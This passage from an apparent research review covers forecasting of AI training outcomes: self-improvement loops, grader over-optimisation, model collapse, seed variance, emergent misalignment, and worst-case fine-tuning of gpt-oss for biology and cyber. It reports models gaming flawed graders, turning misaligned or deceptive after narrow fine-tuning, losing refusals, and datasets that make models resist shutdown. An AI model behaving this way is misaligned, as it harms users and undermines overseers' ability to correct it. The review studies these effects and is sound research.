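On the arithmetic problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar speed for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. On a harder mathematics benchmark, the gains stopped within four rounds. The models' outputs also became less varied. After each round, the models solved more problems when given a few attempts per question, but fewer when given many.

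Song and colleagues traced this loss to the grader's mistakes. The number of problems the model could solve given many attempts no longer fell when they replaced its own judgement with an answer key, but it still fell when they used a model ten times larger as the grader. On some questions, wrong answers that the grader accepted had crowded out rare right ones, as in the last row of the table.

Providing correct answers doesn't guarantee lasting gains either. In *EvoCoT* (2025), models wrote their own reasoning for questions that came with answers, and most stopped improving after one or two rounds. One 7-billion-parameter model rose from 51.2% to 53.5% and then fell to 52.9%. A weaker model improved slightly in the first round and then declined.

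Song and colleagues found gaps close to zero on factual questions, even for models that answered 40% of them correctly, probably because recognising a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. Self-selection may therefore help less on biology tests that mostly measure recall. On Sudoku, most models couldn't reliably check a solution, even though solutions are easy to check. The exceptions all had at least 70 billion parameters. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of small puzzles, and selecting among its own answers would have raised that by 17 percentage points. The smaller models in the same series all had gaps of about zero, so a forecast based on them would have missed this gain.

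### An exponential approach to a limit

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turned the gap into a model of the whole training run. They measure ability by uncertainty, which is lower when the model gives its answers more probability. Solver uncertainty $U_s$ refers to single answers as they come. Verifier uncertainty $U_v$ refers to the best of several answers: the model scores them all, drops those with low scores and keeps the most probable of the rest. The gap is $G=U_s-U_v$, and both uncertainties fall at a rate that depends on it:

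$$\frac{dU_s}{dt}=-\alpha\,(kG-b),\qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt}=-\beta\,(kG-b)$$

Here $t$ counts training epochs and the other letters are constants. Sun and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, so answering improves faster than checking and the gap closes. The solution is an exponential approach to a limit:

$$U_s(t)=U_{s,\infty}+\frac{\alpha\,\delta}{\alpha-\beta}\,e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t},\qquad \delta=G_0-\frac{b}{k}$$

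$G_0$ is the gap at the start and $U_{s,\infty}$ is the final solver uncertainty.

For example, if the solver's uncertainty starts at 1.0 and the verifier's at 0.8, with $\alpha=0.4$, $\beta=0.2$, $k=1$ and $b=0$, the solver's uncertainty falls toward 0.6 and covers half that distance in about 3.5 epochs. This limit is below the verifier's initial 0.8 because the verifier also improves during training.

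The limit is very sensitive to these constants. Changing $\beta$ to 0.3 lowers it from 0.6 to 0.2, but the solver's uncertainty after two epochs only falls from 0.868 to 0.855. The verifier's uncertainty changes more, from 0.73 to 0.69, so a forecaster should measure both uncertainties.

The equations fitted well in the published tests. Sun and colleagues trained small models on mathematics problems for ten epochs, and for their main model the exponential curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty. They suggest fitting the curve to a few early epochs to decide how long to train, but these fits used all ten, so they don't show whether early epochs can predict later ones. Falling uncertainty also doesn't guarantee better answers, since a model can grow more certain of its mistakes. Accuracy did rise in these runs, for example from 30% to 45% for Phi-4-mini on its training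 problems in the MATH dataset, but the form assumed for the equations rules out a later decline in accuracy.

Sun and colleagues also replaced some of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. On MATH, this raised final accuracy by an average of 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 points for Llama-3.2-3B, compared with self-training alone. On the easier GSM8K problems, where self-training already gave both models nearly 89% accuracy, it barely changed one model's accuracy and lowered the other's by 0.8 points.

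Their theory implies that the timing of the outside data hardly matters, and they interpret their results as supporting this. However, Llama scored 53.5% on MATH when they added all the outside data in the first epoch and 51.3% when they waited until the eighth. This 2.2-point difference is about two-thirds of the average benefit from the outside data.

### New information and longer-lasting gains

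Several recent studies start from R-Zero, a system in which one copy of a model writes questions and another answers them. It has no answer key and treats the most common answer to a question as correct. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran it for ten rounds, starting with a 4-billion-parameter model. The average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.2% to 49.1% in round three, then fell. By round ten it was 11.6 points below the starting model's score.

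A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, checked 200 questions sampled from each of the first five rounds. The share of valid questions, meaning those with no contradictions or missing conditions, fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. R-Zero keeps questions on which the model's answers partly agree, in order to find problems of medium difficulty. Of the round-five questions that passed this filter, only 27.6% were valid. The filter therefore favored flawed questions, multiplying the odds that a question was valid by about 0.6.

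To test whether invalid questions harm training, Li and colleagues trained the same model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. One version included 507 invalid questions, which GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired in the other. The model's final score was 46.5% with the invalid questions and 49.9% with the repaired ones.

R-Quest, the paper's own system, first trains the model to recognise invalid questions, using labels from GPT-5.6 Sol. It also rejects questions that repeat the same task in different words. After ten rounds it scored 5.75 points above the starting model, its best result. R-Quest avoided the collapse, but its later rounds added little, since its best score in the first five rounds was already within 0.3 points of the final one.

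R-Quest receives its outside information as labels before the first round, although it replays some of them later. The labels describe questions from five rounds of R-Zero, so they already include examples of problems that appear in later rounds. A developer without an earlier failed run to learn from would have had fewer such examples.

In *SCOPE* (2026), a model writes tasks about documents, and a fixed copy of the original model derives the marking criteria from the same documents. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) lists other systems that draw on text collections or a stronger teacher with fixed weights. *R-Diverse* (2026) instead changes the selection rule, comparing questions by the reasoning skills they require, including across rounds. It reports gains over five rounds, whereas R-Zero typically stalls or declines after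 three.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, propose a way to measure how much new information each round brings. They train a small language model on the questions and answers of one round, then compare how well it predicts the next round's text:

$$C_t=\bar\ell_{t-1}(D_t)-\bar\ell_{t-1}(D_{t-1})$$

Here $D_t$ is the data from round $t$, and $\bar\ell_{t-1}$ is the average per-token prediction error of the small model trained on data from round $t-1$. If $C_t$ is near zero, the new data are about as predictable as the old.

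In a 15-round run of R-Zero, $C_t$ reached zero in round three, accuracy peaked in round four, and a clear decline began in round nine. Four more common signals, including the variety of wording, gave no warning. Wang and colleagues recommend stopping when $C_t$ stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row, which would probably have ended this run near peak accuracy. They report the same sequence with five other methods.

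This is one of the few measures that can signal a decline before the score drops, but it gives little indication of how large the decline will be. It also counts any unfamiliar text as new information, so a round full of invalid questions in unusual wording would look productive.

### The grader as a cause of the result

A stricter grader usually rejects more right answers as well as more wrong ones. If it accepts 60% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, it multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 12 instead of 4.5. But if the model is right 30% of the time, the grader keeps only 21.5% of its answers instead of 41%. Zhang's stricter rule also kept fewer answers, and it gave better results only after the first round. A forecast that treats the grader as fixed would leave out these effects.

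Stricter selection helps only while the grader can still tell good answers from bad ones. Song and colleagues varied the threshold for several grading methods. When the model gave scores out of ten after reasoning, a higher threshold always increased the gap. When it labelled answers correct or incorrect, the gap grew at first and then shrank. In knockout tournaments between answers, later rounds added less because the remaining answers increasingly included errors the grader could not detect.

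Combining graders can help if they make different mistakes. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gap was 5.3 points using labels alone, 2.8 using scores alone, and 7.7 using only answers that passed both.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses this trade-off mathematically for linear regression. Filtering can reduce the random error in generated data, but it also introduces the grader's bias, so the outcome depends on the combination of the amount of data, the size of that bias and the strictness of the filter.

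If training optimises hard enough for a flawed grader's score, that score keeps rising while the intended quality falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it by using a large "gold" model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller "proxy" models to imitate the gold model, using 90,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimised for the proxy score and tracked the gold score.

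They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far the model's outputs have moved from where they started. With best-of-$n$ selection, where the proxy picks the best of $n$ answers, the divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. The gain in gold score was:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

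The second formula is for reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have different values for the two methods and are unrelated to the constants Sun and colleagues use. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ describes the damage from exploiting the proxy.

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. With made-up values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the peak is at $d=2$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of about 22,000 would lose a quarter of the peak gain.

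Gao and colleagues tested this law as a forecast. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results up to $n=1{,}000$, then ran the experiment up to $n=60{,}000$ and report that the predictions were accurate. The constants also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so they could predict the peak for other proxy sizes. When the model being trained was larger, it gained less but peaked after almost the same amount of optimisation. They had less success predicting the proxy's own score, which rose faster than their fits predicted. This matters to developers because they often have no other score to look at.

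The exact formula is less certain than the hump shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning version of the formula to methods that learn from preferences without a separate grader. That version fitted well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of data behind the grader. They treat the quality of each possible answer as a random draw from a normal distribution. A grader that has learned from $M$ comparisons has information about at most $2M$ answers, and the expected best of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. This gives an upper limit on the gain $\Delta$:

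$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread in quality, $K$ is the permitted divergence, and $p$ is the share of answers relevant to a given question. Optimising beyond about $K=\log(pM)$ cannot raise the true score and risks exploiting the grader's errors.

They tested the dependence on $M$ with graders trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large model in place of human judges. With noise-free labels, the predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak quality. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest grader, but the square root fitted better for larger graders. The law still fitted reasonably well when noise changed a third of the labels.

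If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, making 500 times as many comparisons raises it by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues fitted their curves to results they already had. They also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a model over several rounds.

*SCOPE* shows over-optimisation in a training loop. Its grader tended to give longer answers higher marks, and without a control on length the model's answers kept getting longer. The system also needed checks on the task-writing model, which otherwise began writing generic tasks unrelated to the documents.

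Such problems should be smaller when a program can test the answer. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, finds that self-play works remarkably well in those cases. It describes collapse as the default when either the data filter or the link between reward and reality fails. Programs can check many computer security tasks this way, but checking answers in much of biology requires a laboratory experiment.

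### Training on unselected outputs

A grader that accepts everything has $a/b=1$, so on average the odds do not change. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found roughly this for behavioural traits such as flattery and superstitious optimism. They gave a model a trait, collected its outputs, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them and repeated the cycle. The trait mostly held steady or faded. In the experiments with free-form documents, it grew markedly in only 12 of 270 runs. Growth was also sensitive to small changes in the setup. One model became steadily more superstitious with 24 initial examples, but the trait almost disappeared with 26.

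Preference training gave a different result. Roe and colleagues trained models to prefer the latest model's answers to the original model's, which amounts to selecting for difference from the original. Traits often grew when they kept training the same weights, in some runs to an extreme, but rarely grew when they restarted from the original weights each time.

Even when the average stays constant, rare outputs can disappear by chance. A kind of answer that makes up 1% of outputs has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100. If the next model learns only from that sample, it may never produce that kind of answer. With 1,000 samples, the chance of absence is about 0.004%. These losses accumulate over many rounds, and researchers call the resulting degradation model collapse. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) summarises two common findings, that the model's output narrows and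 that the model gradually gets worse at predicting human text.

A common software setting may have sped up some published collapses. *Break Step* (2026) found that the setting reuses the same random numbers for every request and every round, so the same phrases keep being chosen. With fresh random numbers, two models that had lost variety quickly kept almost all of it for three rounds. Five models still drifted slowly without the reuse. Three became incoherent even though their variety scores stayed high, a failure that a forecaster who tracks only variety would miss.

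A good filter can prevent some of the damage. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models on their own outputs for ten generations. Without a filter, compositionality (how regularly the language builds meaning from its parts) rose and then fell. Selecting outputs by how well they served a task sustained compositionality, but discarding outputs at random did not, so the benefit came from the selection criterion and not from the smaller dataset. The early rise also shows that extrapolating from the first few generations can mislead.

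Fresh human data can bring back a kind of answer that has vanished from a model's outputs, while checking the outputs only removes errors. *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026) describes earlier language-model experiments that led researchers to recommend routinely adding some human data.

Splitting the data among several models also slows the decline. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) trained groups of models on their collective outputs for ten rounds. A single model with all the data performed best at the start, but four models with a quarter of the data each performed best over the ten rounds.

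## Replicate runs and unexpected side effects

The outcome of every training run depends partly on random choices, such as the starting values of newly added weights and the order of the training examples. A number called the random seed fixes these choices. The forecasts so far mostly ignore this variation and treat a training recipe as if it had one outcome. Replicate runs use the same recipe with different seeds, so they show how well one outcome predicts another, as replicate populations of microbes do in biology.

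### When runs fall into two clusters

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of tiny models to map this spread. In one task, they trained models on additions up to length 35 and tested them on additions of length 40. They used 200 seeds for each model size, and 250 in a counting task. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that did well on the longer additions and one that did badly. Scores for a single seed could rise smoothly or jump as model size increased, depending on the seed chosen.

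The most common score jumped at a certain size, but the share of runs that scored above 20% mostly rose gradually. So a jump in a series of single runs can come from a gradual rise in the probability of success.

Suppose that every run ends at either 0.25 or 0.65, and that more training data raises the chance of the higher score from 10% to 50% to 90%. The average score then rises smoothly from 0.29 to 0.45 to 0.61. A curve could fit these averages closely even though, at the middle stage, every run misses the average by 0.20. A more useful forecast would give the two possible scores and the probability of each.

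The first stage matters most for misuse. A developer who trains once will probably get 0.25 and conclude that the recipe doesn't work. Someone who trains ten times and keeps the best model has a 65% chance of getting 0.65.

The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so they were not an artefact of all-or-nothing marking. Models with one layer always failed at the longer additions, however wide they were, despite perfect scores at the lengths they had been trained on. The successful cluster appeared abruptly at three layers, although most seeds still failed at that depth.

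Pretraining a large model 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues simulated replicates. They took Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the final layer to random values and trained the models further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They did this 80 times for each proportion of MMLU questions. At 5%, most of the smaller models scored close to zero. At 10%, one cluster of the smaller models stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. When MMLU questions made up more than 20% of the mixture, every run scored around 25% or better. The larger model had no cluster near zero at 10%.

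Much of this split concerns format, since a model near 0% had not learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer. Resetting a layer is also a much bigger disturbance than changing the seed in ordinary fine-tuning. The experiment shows that two clusters can occur in language models, but provides little evidence of how often they do. The clusters were not visible in training loss, whose distribution across 80 seeds had a single smooth peak.

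A grammar experiment suggests that such splits can arise when the training data allow two solutions and the random seed determines which one a model learns. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler wrong one. Other sentences in the training data favoured one rule or the other. When 10% of these sentences favoured the correct rule, models trained with some seeds scored 0% on the test, while others scored 80% to 100%.

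### Variation in training and noise in testing

Larger models also vary between seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. Three runs of the same recipe scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions in mathematics, common sense and logic. The questions were the same each time and the models always chose the most probable next token, so the 7.7-point range came from training. This range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

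Three runs give only a rough estimate of how much results vary. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. An occasional failure, in roughly one run out of three, seems more likely than an even scatter. But one failure in three runs is compatible with a true failure rate from about 1% to 91%.

Formatting errors were again part of the reason for the low score. In the low-scoring run, 41% of answers lacked the final line that the test required, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. The runs differed little in other properties. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their average reasoning length ranged from 132 to 152 words.

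Variation in training differs from noise in testing, which appears when the same finished model gets a different score on a second test. If a forecaster averages $R$ runs and tests each one $m$ times, the variance of the average is:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{test}}^2}{R\,m}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\sigma_{\text{test}}$ is the standard deviation between repeated tests of one model. If $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is 4 points and $\sigma_{\text{test}}$ is 2, the score from one run tested once has a standard deviation of 4.5 points. Averaging a hundred tests of that run only reduces this to 4.0, while averaging four runs tested once each reduces it to 2.2. The choice of questions is a third source of error, which Kirouane and Petrocheilos put at about 3.4 points either way for a test of this size.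 A longer test reduces that error but not the differences between runs.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on two sets of ordinary instructions, using five seeds for each combination. They measured how many of 440 unsafe requests the models fulfilled, which reflects willingness rather than skill. The share rose substantially in every combination, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, one Llama model fulfilled 73% of requests with one seed and 82% with another.

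That gap seems to come from tests in which the models chose their words partly at random, so it combines variation from the wording with variation from the seed. With 440 requests, random wording alone would give a standard deviation of at most about 2 points, and five runs would typically span less than 5 points. The seed therefore probably contributed, although the most extreme of many comparisons will always look large. Fraser and colleagues also tested the models without random wording, which isolates the effect of the seed.

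The effect of the random seed varies greatly between tasks. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model, on 13 tasks with five seeds each. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.07 points for recognising duplicate questions and 18 points for one version of a logical inference task. Larger training sets were weakly associated with slightly less variation.

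Replicate runs can get similar overall scores but answer individual questions differently. On a task about word meanings, the standard deviation of the scores was under 3 points, yet two runs gave different answers to 21% of the questions on average. A forecast of the overall score may therefore be accurate even when a forecast about one particular dangerous question is wrong.

### Side effects of narrow training

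The loss of refusals in the experiments by Fraser and colleagues was already a side effect, since nothing in the training data was harmful. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a stranger one, which they called emergent misalignment. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, the model expressed willingness to harm people when asked about unrelated subjects. The rate depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for showing interesting behaviour, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

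Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested for it in 12 open models. They trained each model once on insecure code and once on secure code, and compared how the two versions completed 240 neutral sentence openings. This comparison controls for any damage caused by fine-tuning on code in general. They repeated the experiment with a second seed.

Only two models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. Seven did so with neither seed, and three with only one. For those three, the difference was in the same direction with both seeds, so the seed affected its size more clearly than its direction. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, lost 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with one seed and 2.06 with the other.

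The seed also affected when misalignment appeared. The 235-billion-parameter model stayed free of significant misalignment up to step 24 of 40 with one seed, but only up to step 12 with the other. On average, models had acquired 93% of the coding skill before misalignment appeared, so stopping early would have avoided most of the misalignment. But Schreiber and Goldstein found these stopping points by testing saved copies of the models, and a developer would have to do the same.

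Insecure code may be an unusually weak trigger for misalignment. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three sets of bad advice, about medicine, finance and extreme sports. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) fine-tuned models on the same three subjects and reports misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% outside the training subject. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

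The headline rate is also a crude measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight models across thirteen datasets and found that models with the same rate on the original eight questions could misbehave in different ways. Rates also depend on how bad an answer must be to count as misaligned. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that varying this threshold changed the rates but not whether they rose or fell after fine-tuning. The direction of change is therefore much safer to forecast than the percentage.

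### Forecasting side effects from the data

A measurement in one subject can predict behaviour in others. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave it on others, such as home repairs. Across models and training settings, the two rates followed nearly the same line:

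$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

$p_{\text{trained}}$ is the rate of unsafe answers on the training subject, and $p_{\text{other}}$ is the rate on the other subject. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With made-up constants $\alpha=-0.8$ and $\beta=0.6$, the predicted rate on the other subject is 21% when the rate on the training subject is 50%, and 42% when it is 84%.

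When Mukherjee and colleagues left out one model and predicted its behaviour from the rest, the line typically explained 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for flattery. It worked less well for some models. In one pairing of subjects, the slope was 0.16 for one model and 0.39 to 0.66 for the others. The slope for unsafe advice also generally fell when they trained only the later layers. The method reduces testing but can't screen a dataset in advance, because it needs a measurement on the training subject after fine-tuning.

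*From Data to Behavior* (2026) attempts such screening by feeding a summary of the training data into the model's internal activity before fine-tuning and measuring how its behaviour changes. In one case, the method predicted that an unintended preference would appear in 23.2% of answers, but the figure after fine-tuning was 63.4%. It correctly predicted the direction of the change but greatly underestimated its size. The prediction took about 10% to 27% of the computing time of fine-tuning, so for small datasets a developer might prefer to fine-tune the model and test it directly.

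Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test, in *Alignment Forecasting*. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. A forecaster had to give the probability that a given dataset would significantly increase a given misbehaviour in a given model. The test cases used the five strongest models, and the forecaster had seen neither those models nor the test datasets during its training.

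Leading language models did poorly when simply asked for a forecast, with AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.65. AUROC is the probability that a forecaster ranks a randomly chosen case where misbehaviour increased above one where it did not, so guessing gives 0.5.

Chen and colleagues did better, at 0.80, by breaking the problem into steps. One language model read the dataset and reported its harmful patterns, and another rated how strongly these pushed towards each misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combined this rating with how broad that push was, how often the misbehaviour had appeared in earlier experiments, and how the target model behaved before training. The dataset mattered more than the target model or the type of misbehaviour.

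The combined method is moderately more accurate than a simple baseline. Misbehaviour increased in about 22% of the test cases, so always predicting 22% would have given an average squared error of 0.17, compared with 0.134 for the combined method. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals but no trained formula, ranked the cases almost as well as the combined method. However, its probabilities were poorly calibrated, so its error was 0.206, worse than the baseline. All the datasets had about 1,000 examples, and the method has not yet been tested on forecasting the effects of reinforcement learning or behaviour in open-ended conversations.

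People also find this task hard. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, asked 21 machine learning researchers to read ordinary-looking datasets and choose which of eight behaviours each would induce. Many datasets induced several, so a random guess was right half the time. The researchers were right 63% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 86%. But 67% of the datasets made models more likely to resist being shut down, so always choosing that answer would have beaten the researchers' score. Much of GPT-5.6 Sol's lead came from choosing it. In 57% of trials, GPT-5.6 Sol named the behaviour the dataset was meant to induce, compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% for random guessing.

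Ye and colleagues also found that 72% of their datasets had the same side effect in all five other models they tried. Among datasets whose side effect three AI forecasters had all failed to predict, the figure was only 53%. Some effects disappeared when they trained the same model again. Side effects may therefore be hard to forecast partly because of chance, which reading the data cannot remove.

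### The order of training stages

A test score measures only part of what a model carries from one training stage to the next. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared models that had reached the same accuracy by supervised fine-tuning or by distillation, in which a teacher model corrects the student's own outputs. The same reinforcement learning then had very different effects on them. The order of the stages also mattered, since reinforcement learning could produce a much stronger student that later distillation harmed.

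*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports a similar result for safety. It matched models on refusals, capability and instruction following after supervised fine-tuning, then gave them identical further training. This training weakened the models' tendency to refuse by different amounts, depending on the data used at the end of their pretraining.

An earlier stage can also help a later one. In *The Order Matters* (2026), a model learned several essay-scoring tasks in sequence and began each later task with a lower loss than it began the first. This shows that skills carry over, but not what would have happened with a different order.

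Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained models either on a mixture of two kinds of data or on reasoning examples first and then the mixture. Answers were in the wrong format 12% of the time with the mixture alone and 33% to 40% of the time with staged training. Staged training also used the reasoning examples twice, so order was not the only difference. In another recipe, changing only the random seed had moved this rate between 3% and 41%.

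A short trial of the next training stage may be more informative than another test of the current model. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on web text, then on music data, then on general instructions. For some models, the first stage also included a little of the music data. A model's performance right after the music stage did not predict how much this early exposure would help it retain the music data later. But the ranking of the training methods was clear very early in the third stage and stayed the same to the end.

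### How many replicates an interval needs

In these experiments, training loss, the language of a model's reasoning and the direction of a change in safety were largely consistent across seeds, so one run may be enough to forecast them. Scores close to a threshold, compliance with an answer format and the size of side effects were less consistent, and the number of replicates needed to forecast them depends on what the forecaster is willing to assume.

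If scores follow a normal curve, an 80% interval for the next run extends $t\,s\sqrt{1+1/n}$ on either side of the average. Here $n$ is the number of replicates, $s$ is their standard deviation and $t$ is a factor that shrinks as $n$ grows. If the shape of the curve is unknown, the forecaster can use the range from the lowest to the highest score, which contains the next score with probability $(n-1)/(n+1)$. The table uses the standard deviation of 4.4 points from the Greek experiment. Its last column is for scores that form two clusters, where the successful cluster is rare.

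| Replicates | 80% interval, normal curve | Chance that the next run falls within the range so far | Chance of having seen an outcome that occurs in 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ± 9.6 points | 50% | 27% |
| 5 | ± 7.4 | 67% | 41% |
| 9 | ± 6.5 | 80% | 61% |
| 19 | ± 6.0 | 90% | 86% |
| 29 | ± 5.9 | 93% | 95% |

Five runs give a usable interval if the scores form a single cluster, and nine give an 80% interval without that assumption. Ruling out a rare success with reasonable confidence takes about thirty runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 runs of each recipe to reliably detect a 6.3-point difference between two recipes, and about 40 of each to detect a 3.2-point difference.

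Few developers can afford thirty runs of a large model. They could run the replicates on a smaller model, but the spread of results may differ on the larger one. In the MMLU experiment, the smaller model's runs formed two clusters, while the larger model's runs on the same data mixture formed one.

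## Fine-tuning experiments in biology and cyber

Most of the experiments described so far trained models on mathematics, code or ordinary instruction-following. A few groups have fine-tuned models for misuse-relevant skills to learn how capable someone with the weights could make them. Some took a finished model and tried to raise its scores. Others withheld dangerous material during pretraining, then measured how much further training it took to restore the ability. They mostly ran each recipe once, so their results provide little evidence about variation between seeds.

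### The worst case for gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, a team at the company tried to find out how dangerous others could make them. The team fine-tuned the larger model, which has 120 billion parameters, once for biology and once for cybersecurity, aiming for the highest scores it could reach (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

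The team assumed an adversary with machine learning expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised training material and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This adversary could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. To imitate this adversary, the team used OpenAI's most effective reinforcement learning methods. Most people who might misuse the model have far fewer resources, so the test should overstate what they could achieve, unless the team overlooked a better method.

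Four internal biology tests covered the stages of an attack (in long written answers), practical knowledge that rarely appears in print, errors in laboratory protocols, and troubleshooting protocols that experts had used but never put online. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests. The comparison models were the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

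Scores on many of the biology tests rose substantially during training. On the written-answer test, the released model scored about zero because it refused every question, while the fine-tuned model exceeded the expert baseline of roughly 20%. On protocol errors, the fine-tuned model stayed below the expert baseline of 54%, even though the team had noticed this weakness early and added training material to address it.

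The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on practical knowledge and lower on the other internal tests. On SecureBio's tests, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, but the team had not fine-tuned the others, so the comparison understates what an adversary could get from them.

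The rise from zero on the written-answer test partly reflects the loss of refusals, so it doesn't measure the gain in skill. The other internal tests are more informative because the released model seldom refused their questions, which are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. Gains on those tests therefore reflect better answers or better use of the web browser that was part of the training. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and to the browser.

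They also trained a version only to stop refusing. It refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities, so it is the right baseline for measuring what the biology training added. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) applies the same idea to a closed model by comparing variants of one checkpoint with and without safeguards.

In cybersecurity, the training achieved little. One set of tests used capture-the-flag contests, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string. The team trained the model on easier contests and kept the professional ones for the final test. Its score on the professional contests rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. The other tests were five simulated networks that required a chain of steps. Every model, including o3, scored 0% on these without hints, so the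 results don't show how close any model was to succeeding.

The original model had never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and web searches produced useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, mistakes with tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that more reinforcement learning added little, because gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning for such skills. On the training curves discussed earlier, the model may have started close to the ceiling for this recipe.

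None of the other methods they tried added more than four percentage points. One was a single round of selection, in which they fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful solutions from a stronger model and saw no improvement. They also fitted a curve to the success rate over repeated attempts and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional contests. That many attempts may be feasible for someone privately searching public code for weaknesses, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

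The study could understate the worst case because the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and the team did not try further pretraining, which might have restored knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI was also evaluating its own product, and the results contributed to its decision to release the model.

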